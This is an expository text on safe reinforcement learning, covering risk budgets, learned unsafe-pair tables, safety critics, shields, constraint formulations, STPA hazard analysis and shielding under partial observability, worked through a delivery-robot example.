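Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, assume that a fixed backup policy takes over after the action. Their method, SAILR, calculates how much riskier this is than letting the backup policy act immediately, and intervenes if the difference exceeds a threshold. If the backup policy always drives slowly, driving fast in the corridor adds 0.10 to the risk. On the ramp it adds nothing, because the robot will fall either way, so SAILR would not intervene there.

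### Limits on single actions add up

Suppose a designer accepts a 20% risk of a fall and blocks any action whose risk, assuming careful behaviour afterwards, exceeds 0.20. Driving fast has a risk of 0.10 in the corridor and exactly 0.20 on the landing, so both actions are allowed. A robot that drives fast in both places falls with probability 0.28, which is more than the designer accepted.

Each check evaluates an action as if the robot will be careful afterwards, but the robot can pass the next check without being careful. If each action may raise the lowest achievable risk by up to $\delta$, then $n$ actions may raise it by up to $n\delta$.

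Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by giving the agent a risk budget for the whole run. The agent starts with a budget $p$, the highest acceptable probability of failure. Whenever it acts, it also assigns a budget $\alpha(s')$ to each state that might come next. If the current budget is $q$, the choice has to satisfy

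$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

where $\beta(s')$ is an upper estimate of the lowest achievable probability of failure from $s'$. The average of the new budgets cannot exceed the old one, and no state can receive less than it needs.

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.20. If it drives slowly in the corridor, the whole budget remains when it reaches the landing, and it may drive fast there. If it drives fast in the corridor, the ramp requires a budget of 1, which uses up 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. That leaves at most 0.10 / 0.9, or about 0.11, for the landing, which is too little to always drive fast there. The robot may still choose its action on the landing at random, driving fast about 56% of the time, which brings the total risk to 0.20.

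Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy obeying these rules keeps the total probability of failure within $p$, both during and after training. They warn that an earlier probabilistic shield without this kind of budget may violate safety in practice. Their method requires the probabilities of the safety-relevant transitions, which a learning agent often doesn't know. Under these rules, whether the agent may drive fast on the landing depends on the remaining budget, so the state has to include that budget.

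### Learning which pairs are unsafe

When the transition probabilities are unknown, an agent can learn the unsafe pairs from experience. Castellano and colleagues keep a table $B(s,a)$ with one entry for each pair. Every entry starts at 0, which means "not known to be unsafe", and can change only to $-\infty$, which means "unsafe". The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Pick a pair $(s,a)$ at random from those whose entry is still 0.
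2. Try action $a$ in state $s$, and observe the next state $s'$ and the damage signal $d$.
3. Add two terms to the pair's entry: $\log(1-d)$, and the largest entry that the table holds for any action in $s'$.

If there was damage, $\log(1-d)$ is $\log 0 = -\infty$, so the entry becomes $-\infty$. If every action in the next state is already known to be unsafe, the maximum is $-\infty$ and the entry also becomes $-\infty$. Otherwise both terms are 0 and the entry stays as it was. A safe pair cannot cause damage or lead to a state without safe actions, so the algorithm never marks one as unsafe.

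For the delivery robot, one try of each action on the ramp is enough, because both always end in a fall. Driving fast on the landing takes five tries on average, because it causes a fall one time in five. The algorithm cannot recognise the danger of driving fast in the corridor until it has marked both actions on the ramp. It then takes another ten tries on average before the robot reaches the ramp again and the algorithm marks driving fast in the corridor too.

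Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of tries before the table is correct is at most

$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\big(|S||A|+1\big)$$

Here $|S||A|$ is the number of pairs and $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. $L$ is the lag, which measures how many steps damage can take to show after an unsafe action. Exposure is the number of times the algorithm tries an unsafe pair, whether or not that try causes damage. Exposure cannot exceed the total number of tries, so the same bound applies.

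The delivery robot has ten pairs (including those in "fallen" and "goal"), a smallest probability of 0.1 and a lag of 1, so the bound is about 480. The true expected number of tries is about 72, including about 20 of unsafe pairs. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose. It matters mainly because it is finite, so an agent can learn to avoid all damage after limited exposure.

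Learning the best policy takes far more data than learning the table. The usual bound on the data required contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million when $\gamma = 0.99$, and the bound grows further with the precision required. Learning the table doesn't require such precision, because a single instance of damage is enough to show that a pair is unsafe.

Rare dangers are still a problem. If driving fast in the corridor led to the ramp once in a thousand tries, the bound would be a hundred times larger. There would also be a 37% chance that a robot could try it 1,000 times without reaching the ramp, and so have no sign that its table was still wrong. Someone who knows a lower limit for $\rho$ can calculate how many tries are enough for a chosen level of confidence, but without that limit, many tries without reaching the ramp prove little about whether the action is safe.

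The proof also assumes that the algorithm can try any pair at any time. This is easy in a simulator, but in reality someone would have to keep putting the robot on the ramp. Castellano and colleagues therefore tested a version that learns from ordinary runs. A simulated robot moved at constant speed around a 5-by-5 square with an obstacle in the middle, and hitting the obstacle or a wall counted as damage. The robot learned the table over two million runs, then trained to reach a goal using only actions not marked as unsafe. In tests after 20,000 and 50,000 further training runs, it reached the goal in all 100 trials, while a standard learner succeeded in 49. The comparison favours the method because the standard learner did not have the two million earlier runs.

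*Assured RL* offers a fairer test, in which agents learned the table and the task together in a small maze. They learned to reach the goal about as quickly as standard agents. Their collisions with walls levelled off, while standard agents kept colliding because they still explored by choosing random actions, including ones they already knew to be bad. The agents with the table also ended a run early if they reached a state with no safe action left, and treated reaching that state as damage without waiting for the damage to happen.

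### Safety critics

A table is impractical for a robot with dozens of joints, whose states and actions are continuous. The usual substitute is a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how dangerous an action is in a given state.

The critic in *FAITH* estimates the severity of future harm. The designer provides a function $h(s)$ that is positive when the state violates safety and larger for worse violations. For an action $a$ that takes the agent from $s$ to $f(s,a)$ with certainty, the ideal critic satisfies

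$$Q^*(s,a) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q^*\big(f(s,a), a'\big)\Big\}$$

The worst harm in a run is the larger of the harm now and the worst harm still to come. Taking the minimum means assuming that the agent will act as well as possible from then on. An action is safe if $Q^*(s,a) \le 0$. Zhang and colleagues train the critic on recorded transitions by adjusting the left side of the equation towards the right. They train a second network to suggest the least harmful next action, because searching through all possible actions would be impractical.

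A learned critic comes without a guarantee, as Zhang and colleagues point out. One reason is approximation error. Another is the discount factor they use in training, which gives distant harm less weight. Suppose $h$ is −1 before a fall and 1 after it, and the discount factor is 0.9. Even a perfectly trained critic would then give a negative value, meaning "safe", to a state from which a fall is certain but at least seven steps away. It would therefore classify the top of a ten-cell ramp as safe. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same error would begin when the fall is 69 steps away.

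*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) tries to make errors less dangerous by training the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy, and draws again if the action's estimated probability of failure is above a threshold. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) notes that this can be slow and can reduce reward, and that an imperfect critic still weakens the safety guarantee. Redrawing also doesn't help in a state like the ramp, where every action should fail the check.

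Critics need examples of failure, so *Learning to be Safe* trains its critic in a preliminary phase in which the agent also tries unsafe actions, then uses the critic on a new task. As an agent improves, failures become rare in its data, and a critic trained only on recent experience may stop recognising them. Ju and colleagues therefore store unsafe examples separately and include a fixed share of them in every round of training. Their critic predicts whether a walking robot will stay upright for a set number of steps, because a small stumble may cause a fall only several steps later. They found that a critic with a longer horizon catches more of these delayed failures but is harder to train and sometimes too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

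### Shields and their effect on performance

A shield can use these labels or a critic to decide which actions to replace. For the delivery robot, it would replace "fast" with "slow" in the corridor and on the landing.

Zhang and colleagues train a network to make the smallest change to an action that satisfies their critic. If no action satisfies it, the network moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. They tested it on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. While walking near a protected region, the robot stayed out of it 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the reward it earned without a shield. After a hard push, it stopped balancing and fell away from the region where a person would be standing.

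Researchers have often assumed that a shield limits how well an agent can eventually perform. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, a 2026 conference paper, prove that this need not be true. They call a shield perfect if it always returns a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. Here a safe action is one that keeps the agent in the safe set with certainty. They treat the perfect shield as part of the environment and prove three results:

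- The agent stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever it proposes.
- Any learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in ordinary MDPs also converges with the shield in place.
- The best policy learned this way, used with the same shield, earns as much as the best policy that never risks failure.

The third result follows from the two properties of a perfect shield. The shield leaves safe actions unchanged, so the agent can still follow any safe policy. It also replaces every other action with a safe one, so the agent can't earn more reward than the best safe policy would. A shield that also blocked some safe actions would lose this guarantee, because the best safe policy might include one of them.

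The theorem assumes that the safe set is not empty and that training always starts inside it. Rewards must be bounded, and neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities may change over time. A perfect shield must also exist, and building one requires the exact safe set. All of this assumes that the agent observes its state, so a shield that relies only on a belief about the state needs separate treatment.

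"No loss of performance" also means only that the shielded agent does as well as the best policy that takes no risk. With the earlier scoring of 10 points for the goal and −3 for each slow step, the shielded delivery robot earns 4 points. By the theorem, no other risk-free policy can earn more, but a robot that always drives fast earns 7.2 on average if falls carry no penalty.

Oh and colleagues tested two shields on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle. One used a learned estimate of safety, and the other simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, accepting the action only if the car could then stop. The simulation-based shield had no violations in five training runs on each task. The learned shield had some, though fewer than two methods without a shield. Agents trained with either shield earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones.

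Neither shield met the theorem's conditions exactly. The learned one sometimes let unsafe actions through, and the other could reject a safe action only because its fallback policy would not have stopped in time. The results suggest that an imperfect shield can still be useful, though the evidence comes from two fairly simple driving tasks.

In practice, a shield can also prevent an agent from learning. If it replaces many different proposals with the same safe action, they all have the same result, and the agent gets no signal about which way to change its behaviour. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this in CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Four of ten agents never learned, scoring between 8 and 32, while the others scored about 136. In one failed run, the shield replaced 55% of the possible actions with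 a single action. A penalty that grows as a proposal gets further from the allowed actions can restore the signal. These failures are consistent with the theorem, which covers only algorithms guaranteed to converge, because deep-learning methods usually have no such guarantee.

The shield also has to stay on after training. The delivery robot gets the same result in the corridor whether it proposes "fast" or "slow", so training does not favour "slow". Without the shield, the robot might drive fast both times and fall in 28% of runs.

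SAILR is meant to produce a policy that can work without the shield. Whenever the backup policy has to intervene, the learner receives a penalty and its run ends as far as training is concerned, so it learns to avoid proposing such actions. Wagener and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is almost as safe as the backup policy, provided that the learner comes close to the best solution of its training problem. The price is some performance. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss compared with any other policy is at most

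$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P + \varepsilon$$

where $P$ is the probability that the shield would have overridden that other policy, and $\varepsilon$ is the learner's own shortfall in training. The highest conceivable total reward is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the shield would override the best policy 1% of the time, the loss from intervention is therefore at most 2% of that maximum. If it would do so half the time, the bound allows the loss of everything.

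## Converting one definition into the other, and where they differ

### From states to pairs

A designer who has marked some states as unsafe can always rewrite the marks as costs on state-action pairs. Wachi and colleagues do this by giving every action in an unsafe state a cost of 1 and every other pair a cost of 0:

$$c(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

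For the delivery robot, the states "fallen, slow" and "fallen, fast" each have cost 1, and every other state has cost 0. The total cost of a run is the number of steps the robot spends in those two states, so a limit on those steps is also a limit on total cost.

Like the failure set, these costs don't indicate how the robot can avoid a fall, because it incurs them only after it has fallen.

### From pairs to states

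The reverse conversion, from unsafe pairs to unsafe states, can fail. Suppose the corridor has a third action, "shortcut", which takes the robot through an office and always brings it to the landing, as driving slowly does. The designer forbids the pair "corridor, shortcut" because the office is private. A robot that takes the shortcut and then drives slowly passes through the corridor, the landing and the goal, as does a robot that drives slowly all the way. Both robots visit every state equally often, so no rule about states can forbid one robot's behaviour and permit the other's.

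This problem arises only when a rule forbids a pair for reasons the states don't include. If a pair is unsafe because of where it can lead, like driving fast in the corridor, the failure set and the transition probabilities determine its label.

The designer could make the office a state and mark it as unsafe. But some forbidden actions, such as sounding a horn at night, don't lead to a distinct state that the designer could mark. A more general fix is to record the last action in the state. Each of the five states then has up to four versions, because the last action could be "slow", "fast", "shortcut" or, at the start of a run, nothing. This gives up to 20 states, and the designer can mark "landing, after shortcut" as unsafe. Only nine of the 20 can occur if the robot starts in the corridor, but a robot with 1,000 states and 50 actions could need 51,000 states.

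Recording the previous action is not always enough. If the robot could also reach the landing by a permitted shortcut from another room, the record would have to include the previous state too.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a method that needs fewer extra states. Every violation leads to a heavily penalised failure state that the agent can never leave. The delivery robot would need only one extra state, and the shortcut would lead there instead of to the landing. The model is then wrong about what happens after the shortcut, since the real robot reaches the landing and can still fall there. This is harmless if the robot must never take the shortcut, but if the designer tolerates it in 5% of runs, the model mispredicts those runs.

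### Costs that depend on the outcome

Zhao and colleagues attach a cost $C(s,a,s')$ to the whole transition, including the next state. Driving fast on the landing might then cost something only when the robot falls. The obvious way to turn this into a cost on pairs is to average over the possible next states:

$$\bar{c}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, C(s,a,s')$$

Averaging a state-action pair's cost over its possible transitions makes no difference if the limit is on expected total cost, because the expected cost of each step stays the same. But it can hide a violation if the limit applies to every transition. Suppose a fall costs 10 and no transition may cost more than 3. If driving fast on the landing causes a fall one time in five and otherwise costs nothing, its average cost is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is within the limit even though each fall exceeds it. For this kind of limit, the pair's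 cost should be the largest that can occur, which here is 10.

Averaging is still safe if the limit is exactly zero and no cost is negative, because the average is then zero only if every possible cost is zero.

### Seven ways to write the constraint

Labels constrain an agent only when combined with a limit. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists seven common combinations of labels and limits. In the table, $\xi$ is a limit that the designer chooses, and $\xi_h$ is a limit for step $h$. Totals and visits may be discounted.

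| Formulation | Labels on | Requirement | How strictly it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | pairs | total cost at most $\xi$ | on average |
| Expected visits | states | number of visits to unsafe states at most $\xi$ | on average |
| Chance of a visit | states | probability of ever visiting an unsafe state at most $\xi$ | up to the stated probability |
| Expected step cost | pairs | cost at each step at most $\xi_h$ | on average at each step |
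| Certain total | pairs | total cost at most $\xi$ | in every run |
| Certain step cost, fixed limit | pairs | cost at each step at most $\xi$ | at every step of every run |
| Certain step cost, varying limit | pairs | cost at each step at most $\xi_h$ | at every step of every run |

"In every run" means with probability 1. The varying limit comes from *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and suits cases such as a speed limit that changes during a drive.

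The expected total is popular partly because it has the same mathematical form as the expected reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into one weighted sum. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that in many applications it is more natural to define safety over a whole trajectory than over particular pairs. In system maintenance, for example, a machine may tolerate a certain number of visits to a hazardous condition. Zhao and colleagues counter that many critical constraints apply at each moment. For example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface, and dropping it once violates that constraint no matter how carefully the robot handled it before.

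### Which formulations reduce to which

Wachi and colleagues call formulation A transformable into formulation B if, for every constraint of type A, some constraint of type B allows exactly the same policies. If the constraint of type B allows only some of those policies, B is a conservative approximation of A, and B is safe to use but may be too strict.

Two of the reductions are simple. The expected number of visits to unsafe states equals the expected total cost if each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. A fixed limit that each step's cost must satisfy with certainty is a special case of a varying limit.

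Turning a limit on a total into limits on single steps takes more work. Let $\eta_h$ be the budget that remains at step $h$. It starts at $\xi$ and shrinks with each cost, so without discounting

$$\eta_0 = \xi, \qquad \eta_{h+1} = \eta_h - c(s_h, a_h)$$

If costs are never negative, the total stays within $\xi$ exactly when each cost is at most the budget remaining at that step. Wachi and colleagues therefore use the remaining budget as the limit for each step, or its expected value when the constraint is on an average. They conclude that a constraint on the expected cost at each step can express constraints on the expected total and on expected visits. They also conclude that requiring the cost at each step to stay within a varying limit with certainty can express the other two formulations that must hold in every run.

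But these step limits depend on the cost the agent has already incurred, or on its policy, so a designer cannot always write them down in advance. Suppose a robot crosses two rooms, can drive slowly or fast in each, and always reaches the next room. Driving fast costs 1, and the total may not exceed 1, so the robot may drive fast in either room but not in both. Fixed step limits that allow driving fast in each room also allow it in both. Changing the costs doesn't help, because the robot enters the second room in the same state whether it drove fast or slowly in the first. The reduction works only if the remaining budget is tracked.

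Limiting the expected number of visits is a conservative way to limit the probability of at least one visit, because the expected number is never smaller than that probability. The gap can be large. If the delivery robot always drives fast in a run of ten steps, it falls with probability 0.28 after the second step and then spends the other eight steps in "fallen", so the expected number of visits is 0.28 × 8 = 2.24. A limit of 0.10 on expected visits would require the probability of a fall to be at most 0.0125.

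Chow and colleagues remove this difference by adding one bit to the state, which records whether the agent has already visited an unsafe state. Only the first visit incurs a cost, so the expected total cost equals the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state. The bit at most doubles the number of states. Without the bit, the expected total cost and the probability are generally not equal. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable cumulative cost can imply a limit on probability, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

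When every limit is zero, all seven formulations allow the same policies, provided they use the same labels and no cost is negative. The reason is the same as for averaging over outcomes. The choice of formulation therefore changes which policies are allowed only when the designer tolerates some cost or risk.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, argue that an expected total cost close to zero is a poor training target when runs last thousands of steps. The agent often stops improving or exceeds the limit, because it is hard to work out which actions caused the cost. A limit of $(1-\gamma)d$ on the expected cost of each step guarantees an expected discounted total of at most $d$, but it is stricter than necessary. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 1$, it allows only 0.01 per step, so it forbids a policy that incurs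 a cost of 0.5 once and none afterwards.

Their own method limits the expected discounted future cost at every state the agent visits, usually to 0.1. If a violation has a cost of 1, outcomes are certain and $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit rules out any violation within the next 229 steps. If outcomes are random, it can allow an action with a 10% chance of an immediate violation.

### Average risk and no risk

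Suppose the delivery robot's expected risk of falling must be at most 0.10, and driving fast all the way has a risk of 0.28. The robot can choose at random before each run, driving fast all the way in 0.10 / 0.28, or about 36%, of runs and slowly all the way in the rest. Over 1,000 deliveries it would fall about 100 times, always in one of the 357 or so fast runs. Anyone standing below the landing during a fast run faces a 28% chance of a falling robot, even though the average is within the limit. Limiting the probability of visiting "fallen" to 0.10 permits the same behaviour, because that probability is also averaged over the random choice. A rule that the robot must never fall forbids driving fast in any run.

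An agent that maximises reward would use its risk allowance differently. With the earlier scoring and no penalty for a fall, drawing lots earns about 5.1 points per run. Driving fast in the corridor and slowly on the landing has the same 10% risk and earns 6.3. The best policy with no risk of a fall earns 4, so requiring certain safety lowers the reward by 2.3 points per run.

Wachi and colleagues also find that algorithms limiting total cost usually aim for a safe policy at the end of training, while those limiting the cost of each step with certainty typically try to prevent violations during training too.

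### Hazards and unsafe control actions in engineering

Safety engineers have a similar pair of definitions that does not rely on MDPs. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how systems such as aircraft and power plants could cause harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. For example, two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard that could lead to a collision, which is a loss. An unsafe control action is one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. For example, the command to engage an aircraft's automatic brakes is correct on landing but unsafe during takeoff. Leveson and Thomas add that the definition has to include the context because engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe.

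Hazards thus resemble unsafe states, and control actions in context resemble unsafe state-action pairs. But a hazard does not always lead to a loss. For example, if a chemical plant releases a toxic cloud, the wind may carry it away from the nearest town. Leveson and Thomas also exclude states that a system must enter to do its job, so "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard. The procedure for computing the safe set has no such exception, so it removes the in-flight state if every action there carries some risk of an eventual crash.

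STPA also covers failing to act, acting too early or too late, and stopping too soon or continuing too long. In an MDP, a designer can mark inaction as unsafe only if waiting is one of the actions. To mark braking as late, the designer needs a state that includes the time since touchdown.

STPA requires analysts to link every unsafe control action to a hazard, and an unsafe action that matches no listed hazard suggests that the list is incomplete. To forbid the robot's shortcut, an analyst would have to name the condition it produces, such as "robot in a private office". An MDP lets the designer forbid the state-action pair without naming any bad state, which is convenient but makes it easier to accumulate rules that nobody can justify.

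Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, turns the definition into a formal one. A hazardous control action consists of a controller, a command, a context, and whether the controller gives or withholds the command. Software can list all the combinations, and engineers then strike out the harmless ones. For the command that opens a train's doors, his analysis gives these results:

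| Context | Giving the command | Withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| moving | hazardous | not hazardous |
| stopped, emergency | hazardous only if late | hazardous |
| stopped away from a platform, no emergency | hazardous | not hazardous |
| stopped at a platform, no emergency, person in the doorway | not hazardous | hazardous |
| stopped at a platform, no emergency, doorway clear | not hazardous | not hazardous |

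Thomas adds an automatic check for contexts where giving a command and withholding it are both hazardous. No control program can be safe there, just as no policy can be safe in a state with no safe action. The check covers the hazards that engineers entered for each context, whereas the safe-set procedure computes later consequences from the transition probabilities.

A fire on a moving train could be such a context, because opening the doors risks injury and keeping them closed traps the passengers. Thomas's solution is to let passengers escape into the next carriage, and he assumes in his table that they can. The remedy is to change the train, because no choice by the door controller would help.

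In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to agents trained by reinforcement learning. They keep hazards as states, and suggest that "unsafe agent actions" would be a better name for the second notion. They split a task into phases because a neural network's individual decisions are hard to list and analyse, then test the trained agent in each phase under disturbances such as sensor noise, delays and wind.

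Senczyszyn and colleagues use the example of a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. Its hazards include coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre, and not reaching its destination. The phases are takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. When tests reveal a problem, engineers change the reward or the training conditions and test again. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no formal guarantee and that people still have to interpret the results.

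### Failures the agent did not cause

A hazard can also arise without any unsafe control action. In one example from the *STPA Handbook*, the brake controller sends the right command on landing, but the aircraft doesn't slow down because the runway is wet.

Suppose that people occasionally bump into the delivery robot on the landing, so that it falls 1% of the time even when it drives slowly. "Fallen" is still the right state to mark as unsafe, because a fall does the same damage whoever caused it. But if a pair is labelled unsafe whenever it can lead to a fall, every action on the landing and in the corridor is now unsafe, and a shield based on these labels would block them all. If the designer instead forbids only driving fast, the robot can drive slowly and fall without breaking the rule.

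A graded comparison is more informative. It takes the risk of an action, assuming the best behaviour afterwards, and subtracts the lowest risk available in that state:

| State and action | Risk of a fall | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| landing, slow | 0.01 | 0 |
| landing, fast | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| corridor, slow | 0.01 | 0 |
| corridor, fast | 0.109 | 0.099 |

The added risk separates the danger caused by the agent's choice from the danger it could not avoid. Wagener and colleagues' comparison with a backup policy works in a similar way.

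State labels can also help find the mistake after a failure. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) checks whether the states a learned policy reaches are in the safe set. If the robot starts on the ramp, no policy could have saved it. If it starts in the corridor, drives fast, reaches the ramp and falls, the mistake was driving fast in the corridor (assuming nobody bumps into it). What it did on the ramp made no difference, although both actions there count as unsafe by their consequences. Every failure that begins inside the safe set involves such a mistake, because an agent can leave the set only by taking an action that risks leaving it.

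In *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (2022), an agent can be blamed for an event only if it had influence over that event. Behaving perfectly after a catastrophic action does not reduce the blame for it. A driver who is usually reckless but has an accident on a day of careful driving is not to blame for that accident. A running total of costs would be a poor measure of fault because it would count the driver's earlier recklessness.

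With several agents, labelling a joint state unsafe does not identify which agent caused the violation. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) labels certain joint states unsafe and treats as a separate problem whether each agent is responsible and to what extent.

Comparing the chances of ever failing can also miss differences in behaviour. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* gives the example of a forest that even careful campers would eventually burn down. The probability of a fire is then 1 for careful and careless campers alike, so carelessness adds no risk by this measure. It is still blameworthy, because it makes the fire happen sooner. Counting only fires within a fixed period, or discounting later ones, would show the difference.

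## When the agent cannot observe the state

Labels on states or state-action pairs help an agent only if it knows which state it is in. Robots often don't know their state, because sensors are noisy and different places can look the same. Researchers model such cases as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are MDPs in which the agent receives observations that may not reveal the state.

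### Beliefs

A POMDP adds a set of possible observations to an MDP, along with the probability $O(z \mid a, s')$ of observing $z$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The full record of the agent's actions and observations is its history, and its belief $b$ gives the probability of each state given that history. When the agent takes action $a$ and observes $z$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

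$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid a, s') \sum_s b(s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)}{\Pr(z \mid b, a)}$$

The sum is the probability of each state after the action, before accounting for the observation. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The belief is a Markov state because it keeps everything in the history that helps predict what comes next. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, as Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. This MDP is difficult to work with because it has infinitely many states, even when the POMDP has only a few.

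### Two landings that look the same

Suppose the delivery robot's corridor now leads to one of two landings with equal probability. One is plain and works as before. On the other, a closing door knocks over a slow robot one time in five, but a fast robot always gets through. The robot's camera shows the same picture on both landings.

| Action | Risk on the plain landing | Risk on the landing with the door | Risk if both are equally likely |
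|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| fast | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

Each landing has a safe action, so both are in the safe set. A robot that cannot tell the landings apart has no safe action, and its lowest risk is 0.10. Choosing between the two actions at random doesn't help, because every mixture also has a risk of 0.10.

If the robot also has a harmless "look" action that reveals which landing it is on, it can look first and then choose the right speed, so the risk disappears. Looking is useful only for what the robot learns, since it changes nothing on the landing.

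If the sensor is right only 90% of the time, one look leaves the robot 90% sure. It picks the wrong speed one time in ten, and when it does, it falls one time in five, so its risk is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A second look doesn't lower the risk, because the robot is back to even odds whenever the two readings disagree. Three looks lower it to 0.0056. If the robot keeps looking until one reading has come up three more times than the other, which takes about four looks on average, the risk is about 0.0003. These figures assume the errors are independent. A dirty lens might cause the same error every time, in which case more looks wouldn't lower the risk.

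No matter how many times the robot looks, there is still some chance that it has misidentified the landing, so no crossing is certain to be safe. The robot can be certain of never falling only if it keeps looking forever and never delivers the parcel.

Labels on states and labels on pairs both fail here. Both landings are safe states. The pair "plain landing, slow" is safe and "door landing, slow" is unsafe, but the robot does not know which of them it would be choosing. Safety therefore has to be a property of beliefs. Let $f(b)$ be the lowest probability of ever failing from belief $b$. If the robot notices when it has fallen, $f$ is 1 after a fall, and otherwise

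$$f(b) = \min_a \sum_z \Pr(z \mid b, a)\, f(b_{a,z})$$

where $b_{a,z}$ is the updated belief. As with states, the right answer is the smallest solution. The agent must choose one action for all the states it considers possible, so $f(b)$ is never lower than the average of $f(s)$ over those states and can be higher. On the landings the average is 0 and $f(b)$ is 0.10 without a look, and the difference is the price of not knowing the state.

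### Why certainty needs only the belief support

A designer who wants the agent never to fail needs to consider only the belief support, the set of states to which the belief assigns a probability above zero. A policy's risk is the average of its risks from the possible states, weighted by the belief, so it is zero exactly when the policy has no risk from any state in the support. The same argument applies to reaching a goal with probability 1.

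*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) uses this fact to replace the infinitely many beliefs with finitely many supports. A robot that is 99.9% sure it is on the plain landing has the same support as one that is 50% sure. The first robot's lowest possible risk is 0.0002 and the second's is 0.10, but neither can cross with certainty.

After each action and observation, the new support contains every state that the action could have led to and that could have produced the observation. Computing it requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities. A designer can then apply the safe-set procedure to supports instead of states, first discarding every support that contains a failure. While the agent runs, the shield tracks the current support and allows only actions that cannot lead to a discarded one.

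Without the look action, the first round discards the ramp and the support containing both landings. The second discards the corridor, because both speeds could lead to a discarded support. With a perfect look action, the corridor survives and the shield allows these actions:

| Belief support | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| corridor | slow |
| both landings | look |
| plain landing | slow, look |
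| landing with the door | fast, look |

With the 90% sensor, both landings stay in the support however many times the robot looks. The shield would let the robot do nothing but look forever. Junges and colleagues therefore require the agent to never fail and to reach its goal with probability 1, and they call a support winning if some policy achieves both. The support with both landings is winning with the perfect sensor but not with the imperfect one. A shield that keeps the agent within winning supports still cannot force it to make progress, but an agent that keeps trying every allowed action will eventually reach the goal, though there is no limit on how long this may take.

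Removing states from a winning support leaves it winning, because the same policy still works. But merging two winning supports may produce one that isn't winning, as with the two landings.

A POMDP with $n$ states can have up to $2^n - 1$ supports, one for each non-empty set of states. If the observation depends only on the state, all states in a support must give the same observation, which can greatly reduce the number. The robot now has six states, which form 63 non-empty sets, but only the two landings give the same observation, so only seven supports are possible. With thirty states that all give the same observation, more than a billion supports would be possible.

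To avoid listing all the supports, Junges and colleagues use a logic solver to find a policy that wins from some support and always responds to the same observation in the same way. Their algorithm then adds a "shortcut", an extra action that stands for following this policy, and searches again. In one small maze, three cells look identical, but the agent must go north from two of them and south from the third, so no fixed response works for all three. With a shortcut, the algorithm finds a policy that first goes north and then takes a different action. The method can miss winning supports, which makes the shield stricter than necessary but not unsafe.

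### What the shields achieved

Carr and colleagues tested such shields on six grid-world tasks. In one, an agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is. In another, the agent must reach a door before a faster robot catches it. The table gives the average number of violations over 5,000 episodes for REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm. Each episode could contain at most one violation.

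| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| shield | 0 | 0 |
| shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros were expected because the shield had a correct model of what could happen. The last row is more surprising, because an agent that trains behind a shield normally has no reason to prefer safe actions. Carr and colleagues switched the shield off at random, more and more often, so that the agent sometimes received the penalty for an unsafe action and had a reason to avoid such actions. This kept violations rare but did not prevent them all.

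Agents that received the belief support as an extra input often learned faster, but without a shield they still violated the safety requirement. The support summarises the past, but an agent also needs to know what its next action could cause.

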